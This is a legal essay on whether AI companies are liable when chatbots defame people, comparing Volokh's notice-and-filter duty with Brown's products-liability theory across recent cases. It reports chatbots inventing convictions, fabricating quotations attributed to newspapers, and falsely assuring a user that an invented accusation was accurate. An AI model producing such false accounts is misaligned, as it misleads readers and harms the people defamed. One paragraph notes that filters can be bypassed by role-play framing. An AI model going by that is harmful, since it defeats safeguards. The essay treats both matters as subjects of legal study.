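# Nina Brown and Eugene Volokh on liability for defamation by AI chatbots

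## Defamation law, products liability law and the false statements of chatbots

Defamation is the legal wrong of communicating to someone a false factual statement that damages another person's reputation. Written defamation is called libel. US courts developed the rules for human speakers and the newspapers, broadcasters and other companies that employ them. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to users, sometimes produce damaging falsehoods about real people that no human wrote. Lawyers disagree about whether the company behind the chatbot should be liable, and on what grounds. In 2023 two US scholars, Eugene Volokh and Nina Brown, published competing answers.

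Volokh came to the problem in March 2023 by asking ChatGPT what a man he calls R.R. had been accused of. Volokh and a coauthor had publicly accused R.R. of arranging a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud and so hide online criticism of his clients. ChatGPT's answer described a similar scheme but added a 2019 guilty plea to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and a sentence of three years' probation. In *Large Libel Models*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh wrote that to his knowledge no such prosecution or plea had taken place. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT changed the date of the plea to 2018 and added a count of aggravated identity theft. When he asked for quotations, it generated three, attributed to the Guardian, Reuters and the Washington Post. He asked for more of the Reuters story and received a full paragraph that included a sentencing date. Volokh searched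 for the quotations and for any record of the case, and found neither.

Volokh first attributed the R.R. plea to the newer GPT-4, then corrected himself. It came from ChatGPT-3.5, and GPT-4 did not repeat it. But when he asked GPT-4 for newspaper articles about at least six real crimes by real law professors, at least four of the six items it returned seemed entirely bogus. One of these described a former dean's ten-month prison sentence for tax fraud and included a quotation from a US attorney.

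Volokh told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the episode set him wondering about the legal consequences (*Can AI be sued for defamation?*, 2024). He convened legal experts for a virtual symposium on AI and free speech, and the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, which he edits, published the papers in its third volume. Volokh taught First Amendment law at UCLA for 30 years and, according to the Federalist Society, is now a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution. Brown, who teaches communications law at Syracuse University, proposes in *Bots Behaving Badly* (p. 389) that products liability law replace or supplement defamation law's tests of fault. Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023, p. 489) that existing defamation law can reach AI companies, especially when they have had notice of a specific falsehood and have not blocked it.

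*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley 2023), an article in the same volume, explains how a program can accuse a man of a crime when no source contains the accusation and no employee wrote it. Developers train a language model to imitate an enormous body of text. The model then builds an answer by repeatedly predicting which words should come next, given the prompt and the words already on the screen. The predictions tend to be accurate for people who appear often in the training text, such as Richard Nixon, but for people who appear rarely, the model falls back on statistical association. ChatGPT-3.5 generated the claim that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he has written academic articles about trade secrets. Since real reports of crimes quote officials and newspapers, an imitation of such a report includes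 quotations too. This explanation fits R.R.'s case, because his name already appeared near discussion of fraudulent court orders, and stories of that kind often go on to report a guilty plea.

### The elements of defamation and the levels of fault

States differ in how they word what a defamation plaintiff must prove. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over the output of Google's AI tools, Judge Adams (2026) listed Delaware's five elements: the statement must be defamatory; the defendant must have published it to a third party; it must refer to the plaintiff; the third party must understand its defamatory character; and there must be injury.

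In defamation law, a statement is "published" once one person other than the plaintiff reads it, so a chatbot's answer in a private chat window can qualify. Volokh compares it with an old kind of libel case, in which a former employer writes to a prospective one that a job applicant is a thief. The writer can be liable even though only one person reads the letter.

The reader must also be able to take the statement as fact. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* (2023), Volokh said that a user who asks a chatbot to make up an accusation against someone knows the answer is fiction, while a user who asks whether that person has committed any crimes wants information and will probably read the answer that way. Companies warn users that their chatbots make mistakes, but Volokh does not think a warning is enough to defeat a claim, because someone who begins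 a sentence with "rumor has it" also signals doubt and can still be liable for what follows.

A Georgia court gave such warnings far more weight in May 2025. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over an invented embezzlement claim. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that, given ChatGPT's disclaimers, no reasonable person could have understood the output as stating actual facts. Adams declined to rule on Google's disclaimers in the Starbuck case before the parties had gathered evidence about who saw what. The effect of a disclaimer therefore remains unsettled and may well depend on its wording and how prominently the company displays it.

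The First Amendment requires fault in addition to these elements, and the degree of fault depends on who is suing and about what. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official cannot recover damages for a defamatory falsehood without proving "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it does not require spite. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

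Private figures have less to prove. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person who sues over a statement on a matter of public concern must show at least negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would. A plaintiff who shows only negligence can be compensated only for injury they can prove. They must also prove actual malice to get punitive damages or presumed damages, which a jury may award without evidence of a specific loss.

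The rule is looser still for private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting company had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court let the contractor keep presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice, because the report did not concern a public matter. Volokh, who admits he is simplifying, says that plaintiffs in such cases can recover every kind of damages by proving negligence. His examples of private matters are accusations of adultery and, in many courts, of a low-profile crime. The rule is relevant to chatbots because an invented conviction for a minor offence is the sort of thing they produce about obscure people.

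R.R. would face the hardest test, actual malice, if he is a public figure, as the Columbia Journalism Review describes him. Presumably nobody at OpenAI knew that the statement about a guilty plea existed, so nobody there knew it was false. Volokh himself considers actual malice virtually impossible to show in the typical case of this kind, where the company has heard nothing about the output.

### The three kinds of product defect

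Products liability law makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. It developed around physical injuries from things like cars, drugs and power tools. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when a particular unit departs from the intended design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a cracked neck. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, and so in every copy, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiff typically has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could feasibly have adopted. A failure to warn is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

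Products liability is attractive in a case like R.R.'s because a court that asks whether a product was defective looks at the product and its designers' choices, and does not have to decide whether anybody knew that a particular sentence was false. But a false sentence about a stranger is very different from an exploding bottle, and the person it harms has often never used the product.

### Section 230 and generated text

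Volokh and Brown agree that AI companies should have no blanket immunity. Brown wants a clear framework for assigning liability, and expects it to encourage innovation and make companies attend to speech harms before they happen. Volokh spends much of his article rejecting arguments for immunity. One of these is that if nobody can own the copyright in text that a chatbot generates, perhaps nobody has published it either. John Goldberg, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, endorses Volokh's answer. Who owns a text and who is responsible for circulating it are separate questions, and no publisher has ever defeated a libel suit by showing that the text was not eligible for copyright.

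Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a much stronger candidate. The 1996 statute forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If Google links to a page that falsely accuses someone of murder and shows a snippet of it, the victim can sue the page's writer but not Google. A service loses this protection when it is itself a provider of the content, which the statute defines to include anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information.

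Jeffery Battle's lawsuit against Microsoft shows why generated text probably falls outside the Section 230 shield. Battle is an aerospace expert, and a man with a nearly identical name, Jeffrey Battle, went to prison for a terrorism offence. An ordinary search would have turned up accurate pages about each of them. Microsoft's Bing, running on a GPT model, merged the two by describing the aerospace expert and then adding that "Battle, however," had received a sentence of 18 years. As Volokh explained to the Technology Policy Institute, Battle is suing over that false connection, which came from no outside page.

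Chris Cox, who coauthored Section 230 as a member of Congress, reads it the same way. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes him as saying in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar that year during the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, though neither remark binds a court.

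The companies also have a case. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts tend to stretch Section 230 as far as they can, and that some have refused to hold a company responsible for the results of a "content neutral" algorithm. By that reasoning, a chatbot that processes a user's input neutrally might qualify for protection. But those precedents concern algorithms that sort or match other people's posts without altering them, whereas a chatbot writes new sentences. The user's role also complicates the question. According to Reason, the law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts could come to treat the model and the person prompting it as co-creators of some kind, a status with no clear precedent.

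Henderson and colleagues caution that whether Section 230 applies depends on how the particular system works. They analyse several designs, including a basic model trained on the internet, a system that only extracts quotations, and a retrieval-augmented system, which looks up documents and uses them in generating its answer. Volokh agrees that the statute would protect a tool that gave only links and accurate quotations, which he regards as a very smart search engine. Systems in the middle of this range are harder to classify. In June 2026 The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in US courts, and both allege that AI summaries of published documents overstated the accusations in them. A summary stays closer to its source than the invented plea of R.R. does, but if the overstatement is the program's own, Volokh's reasoning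 about Battle should still apply.

By late 2026 no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a defamatory statement that a chatbot composed. The nearest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors who had lost money in a penny-stock fraud alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated text and images for the scammers' Facebook ads. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although the scammers had inspired the language, it was "still the creation of Meta." On the same day he applied the statute to a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Together the two rulings draw the line about where Volokh would. But *Bouck* was a fraud case, and Seeborg was ruling only on allegations. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*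 (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he dismissed the suit in June because federal securities law barred it. *The Pipe Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, discusses an earlier decision in the same federal district, which held that a website keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate what others post.

The libel cases have avoided the issue. The Georgia court decided *Walters* on ordinary principles of fault and damages. In the Starbuck case, Google based its motion to dismiss on damages, publication and actual malice, and assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams took no position on the novel questions. A regional court in Munich was more direct in 2026, when it issued a temporary injunction against Google on the ground that the AI Overviews above its search results are Google's own content, as Techdirt reported.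 The court applied German law, so its ruling does not settle how an American statute should be read.

### Fault without a human author

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove fault, and the fault rules assume a person behind the statement. RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the present structure "entirely presupposes a real human speaker with a real human state of mind." This is true even when the defendant is a corporation. Under the rule that Adams applied to Google, a public figure who sues an institution must ultimately prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper those individuals are reporters and editors, but there was no such individual when ChatGPT generated the sentence about R.R.

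Volokh argues that fault can lie with people at the company who learn of the falsehood from a complaint and, in private-figure cases, also in careless software design. Brown doubts that courts can readily assign the required state of mind to a chatbot or its developers, and turns to products liability law. Their approaches are similar on negligent design, where Volokh borrows from products liability by analogy. They differ on whose state of mind, or what product flaw, makes a company responsible for a sentence that none of its employees wrote.

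## Volokh's duty to block false statements after notice

Volokh argues that a company acquires the necessary state of mind when somebody tells it about the falsehood. He made the argument in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a part of his article that he posted in draft on The Volokh Conspiracy in 2023. He concedes that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the output of the New York Times, so plaintiffs have to prove the same kinds of fault. He also concedes that a company is very unlikely to know, while designing a model, that the model will defame a particular person.

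Suppose R.R. writes to OpenAI, pointing out that the quotations ChatGPT attributes to newspapers never appeared in them and that no record of a federal prosecution exists. An employee can check the quotations by searching Google and the news database Lexis/Nexis. Someone at OpenAI then knows that the statement is false, or at least that it probably is. Volokh argues that if the company does not act fairly promptly and ChatGPT keeps giving users the same account, OpenAI is communicating a falsehood knowingly or recklessly, which is actual malice, so even a public figure could win.

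The argument depends on treating each answer as a new communication. A newspaper that learns of an error the day after printing did not know of it when it published. But ChatGPT generates a new account of R.R. for each user who asks, so an answer it gives on Tuesday is published after a complaint received on Monday.

Volokh's main authority is *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989). The plaintiff had made audiotapes available that supported his side, but nobody at the newspaper listened to them. The Supreme Court held that such "purposeful avoidance of the truth" can establish actual malice. Volokh compares OpenAI to a Times reporter who calls R.R. for comment, hears that he never pleaded guilty to anything, and publishes the story without looking into it. The comparison somewhat overstates reporters' duty to investigate. In the same opinion, the Court said that failing to investigate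 does not by itself establish actual malice, and that a bare denial need not alert a journalist to an error, because denials are so common. But a complaint like R.R.'s goes well beyond a denial by identifying quotations that anyone with a search engine can look for.

OpenAI might argue that it is not communicating anything, since no employee wrote, edited or typeset the sentence. Volokh replies that bookstores and newsstands do not write what they sell, yet they are liable once they know, or have reason to know, that a particular publication is defamatory. Courts have applied the same reasoning to property owners. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a tavern owner could be liable for defamatory writing that stayed on a restroom wall after the bartender had heard about it, though Volokh also cites an Ohio decision that reached the opposite result. He thinks AI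 companies should be at least as liable as bookstores, because they build the programs that generate the falsehoods and can do something to reduce them.

Volokh is inclined to think that a company should not have to investigate who is right when its chatbot accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person disputes it. He limits the duty to statements that the company can easily confirm are false, especially quotations that appear neither in the training data nor anywhere on the internet. By that test, the duty should usually cover complaints about AI summaries that overstate a real document, since an employee can compare the two.

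### The filter and its errors

OpenAI has no stored copy of the sentence about R.R. to remove, as a bookseller could remove a libellous book from the shelf. It can only try to stop ChatGPT from producing another one. Volokh therefore sketches a method that filters the model's answers without changing the model. After an employee has checked a complaint, the company adds the false assertion to a table. Each time the model generates an answer, separate code compares it with the table and deletes any barred assertion before the user sees it. The company writes this code once and then only adds an entry for each later complaint.

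Volokh suspected that OpenAI already ran code of this kind for other purposes. When he asked for quotations from a racist leaflet at the centre of a 1952 Supreme Court case, he received them with a note that they did not represent OpenAI's views. He thought a separate program had probably inserted the note, though a company can also train a model to add such notes itself. His firmer evidence is that OpenAI had publicly described its efforts to detect and respond to misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. Volokh argues that if OpenAI could act on those, it could also act on a specific libel that someone had reported.

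Blocking a false statement is difficult because a language model rarely gives the same answer twice. A filter that looks for R.R.'s name near the words "pleaded guilty" would miss an answer in which he "admitted wire fraud" or "received probation for his part in the scheme". If the company loosens the match, the filter will also delete true statements, such as a sentence explaining that R.R. has no fraud conviction, or an accurate account of what Volokh accused him of. Volokh admits both kinds of error but replies that a company only has to take reasonable steps, and that an imperfect filter would still reduce the damage.

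OpenAI appears to have used a much cruder filter. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a bribery conviction that ChatGPT had invented, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment claim. Blocking a name prevents the libel, but it also blocks every true statement about that person and anyone else with the same name. Volokh's table would block only a particular assertion about a particular person, which is narrower but harder to build.

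People can also get around filters, for instance by asking a chatbot to write its answer as a scene from a play. Volokh does not see this as a serious problem for libel, because most of the harm to R.R. would come from users who type in his name to find out about him. Those who trick the filter probably realize that the result is unreliable, so they are less likely to think worse of him.

Volokh would let a company escape the duty by proving that no workable filter exists, or that running one would take a large staff of moderators like Facebook's. He doubts that many companies could prove either. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and he finds it hard to believe that the same company could not check an answer for one man's name next to an embezzlement conviction. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because the filter has to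 run on every answer and distinguish a false accusation from a discussion of it. Still, Volokh is surely right that the company should have to produce the evidence, since only it knows what its systems can do.

### Copyright takedowns and a proposal for Section 230

Copyright law already has a notice system, in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A website that hosts uploads can avoid damages for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice from the copyright owner. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice, and the site can then restore the material unless the owner goes to court.

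Volokh's proposal would require more of an AI company than section 512 requires of a website. A website can comply by removing the copy named in the notice, without watching for new uploads. An AI company would have to block future output that may repeat the false statement in different words. The website can also leave the copyright owner and the uploader to settle who is right. A chatbot's answer has no uploader to defend it, so the employee who checks the complaint is the only safeguard against people who want to suppress true statements. Volokh had accused R.R. himself of using fraudulent court orders to hide criticism. The proposal also lacks a formal procedure like section 512's. Volokh derives the duty from the ordinary rules on fault, so courts would have to decide case by case what a complaint must contain and how quickly a company must respond.

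The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) proposes a statutory version of this duty, under which a company would lose Section 230 protection if it failed to act after notice. This would protect companies more than Volokh's approach does, because it assumes that Section 230 covers generated text. Public figures would notice little difference, since under either scheme they could normally sue only after the company had ignored a complaint. Private people would lose more, because Volokh also leaves room for negligent design claims when nobody has complained beforehand.

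### Disclaimers and *Walters v. OpenAI*

Companies would prefer to deal with false output by warning users about it. Volokh thinks they should warn users, but that warnings will not protect them from libel suits. In The Volokh Conspiracy, he writes that a user who accepts a disclaimer may give up their own right to complain about bad information, but cannot give up R.R.'s. A newspaper likewise could not protect itself by printing on its front page that some of its stories may be inaccurate. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who repeats a libel can be liable even if they say they do not believe it.

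Defamation law has exceptions for doubtful claims. Some courts, for example, protect "neutral reportage", meaning accurate and disinterested reports of serious charges that a responsible organization has made against a public figure. Volokh takes these narrow privileges as evidence that a warning is not generally enough to avoid liability, since otherwise nobody would need them. Neutral reportage would probably not protect a chatbot that invents a charge, because no organization made the charge. Labelling the output as fiction might well avoid liability, but Volokh notes that this would be a poor business model for companies that advertise their chatbots' reliability.

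In *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, Volokh argues that libel law lets people sue an unreliable gossip paper even though its readers ought to know better. He was answering readers of his blog who objected that anyone who believes a chatbot has only themselves to blame. But he accepts that a statement must look like a factual assertion to a reasonable reader, and OpenAI won on this point in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

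Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights and was a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited the website AmmoLand and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit the foundation had brought against Washington state's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes the exchange. Riehl pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. When he gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet, but after two more attempts it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money. Riehl asked for news reports, and ChatGPT answered that its information ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. He found within about 90 minutes that the accusation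 was false and never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, so Walters lost without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that she ruled against him on three separate grounds: defamatory meaning, fault and damages.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen the general disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, and had read in the same conversation that it could not open the link. Cason added that because Riehl did not believe the accusation, it had no defamatory meaning as a matter of law.

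Cason ruled on both negligence and actual malice in an order that *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes at length. Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed, or that OpenAI had failed to follow them. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make mistakes. Cason rejected this argument because it amounted to strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took. She also found that Walters was a public figure and had not shown actual malice. OpenAI's expert had described the company's efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut him. Nor had Walters shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer was likely to be wrong.

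Walters also had no damages to recover. He conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Presumed and punitive damages would also have required actual malice because the subject was a matter of public concern.

The ruling on meaning is the part that conflicts with Volokh's view, though perhaps less than it first appears. Riehl was unusually well warned, and someone who asks a chatbot with web access about a stranger may see none of the warning signs he saw. Yet Cason also gave weight to OpenAI's standard disclaimers, and according to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind have no future if those are sufficient. Walters had argued, in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, that OpenAI was behaving like a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying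 that it may not be true. AEI defends the result as good policy because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot gives them. But a warning is easy to add and does nothing for the person defamed if readers ignore it, which they may do more often as they come to rely on AI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that this will make Cason's assumption about the reasonable user harder to sustain.

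Cason's ruling on actual malice fits Volokh's theory well. Walters had not complained to OpenAI before he sued. His pleading, excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, relied partly on Riehl having questioned the accusation in the chat and received assurances from ChatGPT that it was accurate. But challenging a chatbot does not inform anyone at the company, and Volokh's argument requires that someone there know about the false statement.

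### Notice in *Starbuck v. Google* and *Keene v. Google*

Robby Starbuck says he notified Google repeatedly. According to his complaint, as Adams summarizes it, he discovered in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day and emailed with him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer Gemini. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

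Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements that he dates between August 14 and October 17, 2025, all after the letters. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of assault and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. When Starbuck filed the suit, Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that proof that the output continued after Google's executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might show actual malice. He contrasted the case with *Walters*.

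On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss it. Google had relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished that case on several grounds. Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including expert testimony about the disclaimers, and Adams had no such evidence. Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. And Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the output, whereas Starbuck alleges that he warned Google before all 22 statements and that it did nothing.

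Google also objected that letters to its lawyers did not show knowledge by the people responsible for its AI. Adams would not rule that the legal department had no such responsibility, because many people help create and manage these systems. The same practical question arises under Volokh's theory, since in a large company the person who opens the complaint may never speak to the person who can change the filter.

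The decision falls well short of finding Google liable. At this stage, Delaware requires only that success be possible, a standard that the introduction to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a conversation with Volokh, calls "unusually permissive". Adams even gave Starbuck the benefit of the doubt on Gemini's supposed confessions that Google had engineered it to damage him and that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Surviving this stage may mean little, since Cason refused to dismiss *Walters* but later ruled for OpenAI.

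The greatest uncertainty is what the letters contained. Neither side gave them to the court, and Adams held only that they might have identified the same 22 statements. Under Volokh's theory, their contents could decide much of the case. A letter complaining that Gemini called Starbuck a rapist would oblige Google to block that accusation, but would give Google little warning that Gemini would invent a shooting. Starbuck's best examples may be the repeated statements. He alleges that on four separate days in August 2025, Google's AI placed him at the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot. If the letters mentioned that claim, its recurrence is close to what Volokh had in mind. If they complained only in general terms that Gemini kept making false statements about him, Starbuck needs a broader duty than the one Volokh describes, and a filter that lists known falsehoods would not have been enough to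 protect him.

James Keene's suit against Google in an Illinois federal court is a clearer example. Keene is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, and his story became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, treating Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Google had argued that its AI Overviews were not statements of fact because they carried a warning about mistakes, but Durkin found that the parties disputed whether the warning had appeared.

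In an amended complaint of October 14, Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence without parole. He says he complained that month and that Google apologized privately for an error by its AI. On June 15, 2026, he alleges, an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina. If he can prove this, Google had more than a year to block one specific and easily checked falsehood. His other new examples, such as an Overview that called him a former drug "kingpin", involve different accusations and raise the same difficulty as Starbuck's. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it on October 15.

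## Brown's case for treating defamatory output as a product defect

If a company's duty begins only when someone complains, it comes too late for a job applicant whose prospective employer has already read a false answer about them. Under Brown's approach, courts would examine how the company built the chatbot, so the company could be liable for the first false answer as well as later ones.

Brown's argument starts with mens rea, the legal term for a culpable state of mind. She writes that defamation law requires courts to assess it, and that they will have difficulty assigning it to a chatbot or its developers. Calvert (2025), in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*, quotes her as saying that chatbots "cannot act carelessly or recklessly." According to Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review of the article, Brown argues that developers will almost never have the intent that current law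 requires.

This premise is strong for actual malice, which depends on what somebody knew or suspected. It is weaker for negligence, since a company can fail to take reasonable care whatever its engineers were thinking. Tenzer, in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that AI does little to disrupt proof of defamation because people and companies still create and curate the systems. Ayres and Balkin (2024) agree with Brown that AI programs lack intentions. They conclude that liability should depend on whether the people and organizations behind a program took reasonable care in designing, training and using it. Brown looks to products liability law for a way to decide this.

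### A separate claim or a test for negligence

Brown suggests that products liability law could give the victim an alternative to a defamation claim, or help a court assess fault within one.

To win a separate product claim against OpenAI, R.R. would have to show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design is defective, that the defect caused his injury, and that products liability law compensates that kind of injury. In a defamation claim, he would still have to prove that OpenAI communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else. He would use the rules on defective design only to show that OpenAI had been negligent, and the court could borrow the reasoning behind those rules without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

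A separate products liability claim is more ambitious because it might let a public figure win without proving actual malice, though Kaminski doubts that the Supreme Court would accept this. Using products liability to measure negligence would change much less and would mainly help private figures. This approach also fits Dickinson's (2026) advice in *Law Proofing the Future* that courts should adapt established common-law rules to AI instead of waiting for new statutes.

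### Is a chatbot a product?

According to Kaminski, Brown thinks a chatbot's defamatory output is a product defect. The main authority against her is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people sued the American publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They had relied on the book to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. Sneed (1991), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a book's paper and print may be a product but that the ideas and expression in it are not. He said that other areas of law, including libel, govern those.

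Sneed reasoned that products liability law developed around tangible things such as tires, cars and insecticides, and that authors would hesitate to share ideas if they could be liable without fault. The second reason has less force against a design-defect claim, because the test of a reasonable alternative design is close to negligence. Sneed also rejected the negligence claim, because publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of the books they publish. But this publisher had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, whereas OpenAI built the system that composed the sentence about R.R.

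Sneed did accept that an aeronautical chart can be a product. He compared a chart to a compass, which can injure people by leading them over a cliff, and added that software may be another example if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". Brown's supporters could say that ChatGPT is software of this kind, since people use it to get accurate answers and it gave a false one, but people use encyclopedias for the same purpose. A paragraph about a man's criminal record looks much more like an encyclopedia entry than a compass reading, so *Winter* is a serious obstacle to the separate claim. It does not prevent a court from borrowing the design-defect test within a libel case, because Sneed left expression to the law of libel.

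*Garcia v. Character Technologies* seemed to offer a way around *Winter*. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had become addicted to Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let much of the case proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that she treated the app as a product when the alleged defect arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

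Conway also held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app. By that reasoning, a libel plaintiff in Jeffery Battle's position might have a product claim against OpenAI as well as Microsoft, since Bing ran on OpenAI's model.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's decision. On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle all their claims, according to *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026). *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI agreed that month to settle suits by several families. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's ruling on allegations, which other courts may follow or ignore. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) finds that most courts have asked whether individual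 design features were defective, without having to call the whole service a product.

The features in those cases include beauty filters, methods of maximizing engagement, and failures to verify users' ages. A plaintiff can describe what is wrong with them without relying on any particular message. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, for example, the parents of young men who died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was independent of its role in publishing what users posted. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* accepts that principle but warns that it is hard to apply when nobody can separate the alleged defect from the information communicated.

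A libel claim has this difficulty because R.R. has no injury without the false sentence. *The Listener's First Amendment* distinguishes people harmed by what a chatbot said to them, as in *Garcia*, from people harmed by what it said about them, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Even *Garcia* may fall on the wrong side of Conway's line. AEI objected that, although the plaintiff alleged dangerous design, the case was about whether a chatbot's words had caused harm. That objection applies with more force to R.R., who may never have used ChatGPT.

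The best reply is that R.R. can describe the flaw without mentioning the accusation. A system that presents quotations without checking them has the same flaw whether the invented quotation praises or condemns him. This describes well what OpenAI did wrong, but it does not make the sentence a product. A court would still have to decide whether the sentence was false and damaging, so the case would closely resemble a libel case. *Garcia* therefore supports examining design choices within a defamation claim more than it supports replacing defamation law.

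### Lost reputation and the economic loss rule

The economic loss rule generally prevents people from using tort law to recover purely financial losses caused by a defective product. If a van's engine fails and its owner loses a week's business, the owner normally has to rely on the contract or warranty. If the brakes fail and the van hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can recover lost wages as well as medical costs in tort.

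Brown does not consider the rule a problem, according to Kaminski, and there are good reasons to agree. The rule exists largely to hold buyers and sellers to their bargains, and R.R. made no bargain with OpenAI over what ChatGPT would generate about him. Lost reputation is also not a purely financial harm, and defamation law compensates people for humiliation and lost standing in their community too.

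But courts sometimes apply the rule to strangers too, such as a shop that loses customers because someone's negligence has closed a bridge. And the *Restatement (Third)* allows recovery for economic loss only when it results from harm to a person or to property other than the defective product. If a court took "harm to a person" to mean bodily injury, R.R.'s lost job would not qualify. A defamation claim avoids this problem because defamation law compensates damage to reputation.

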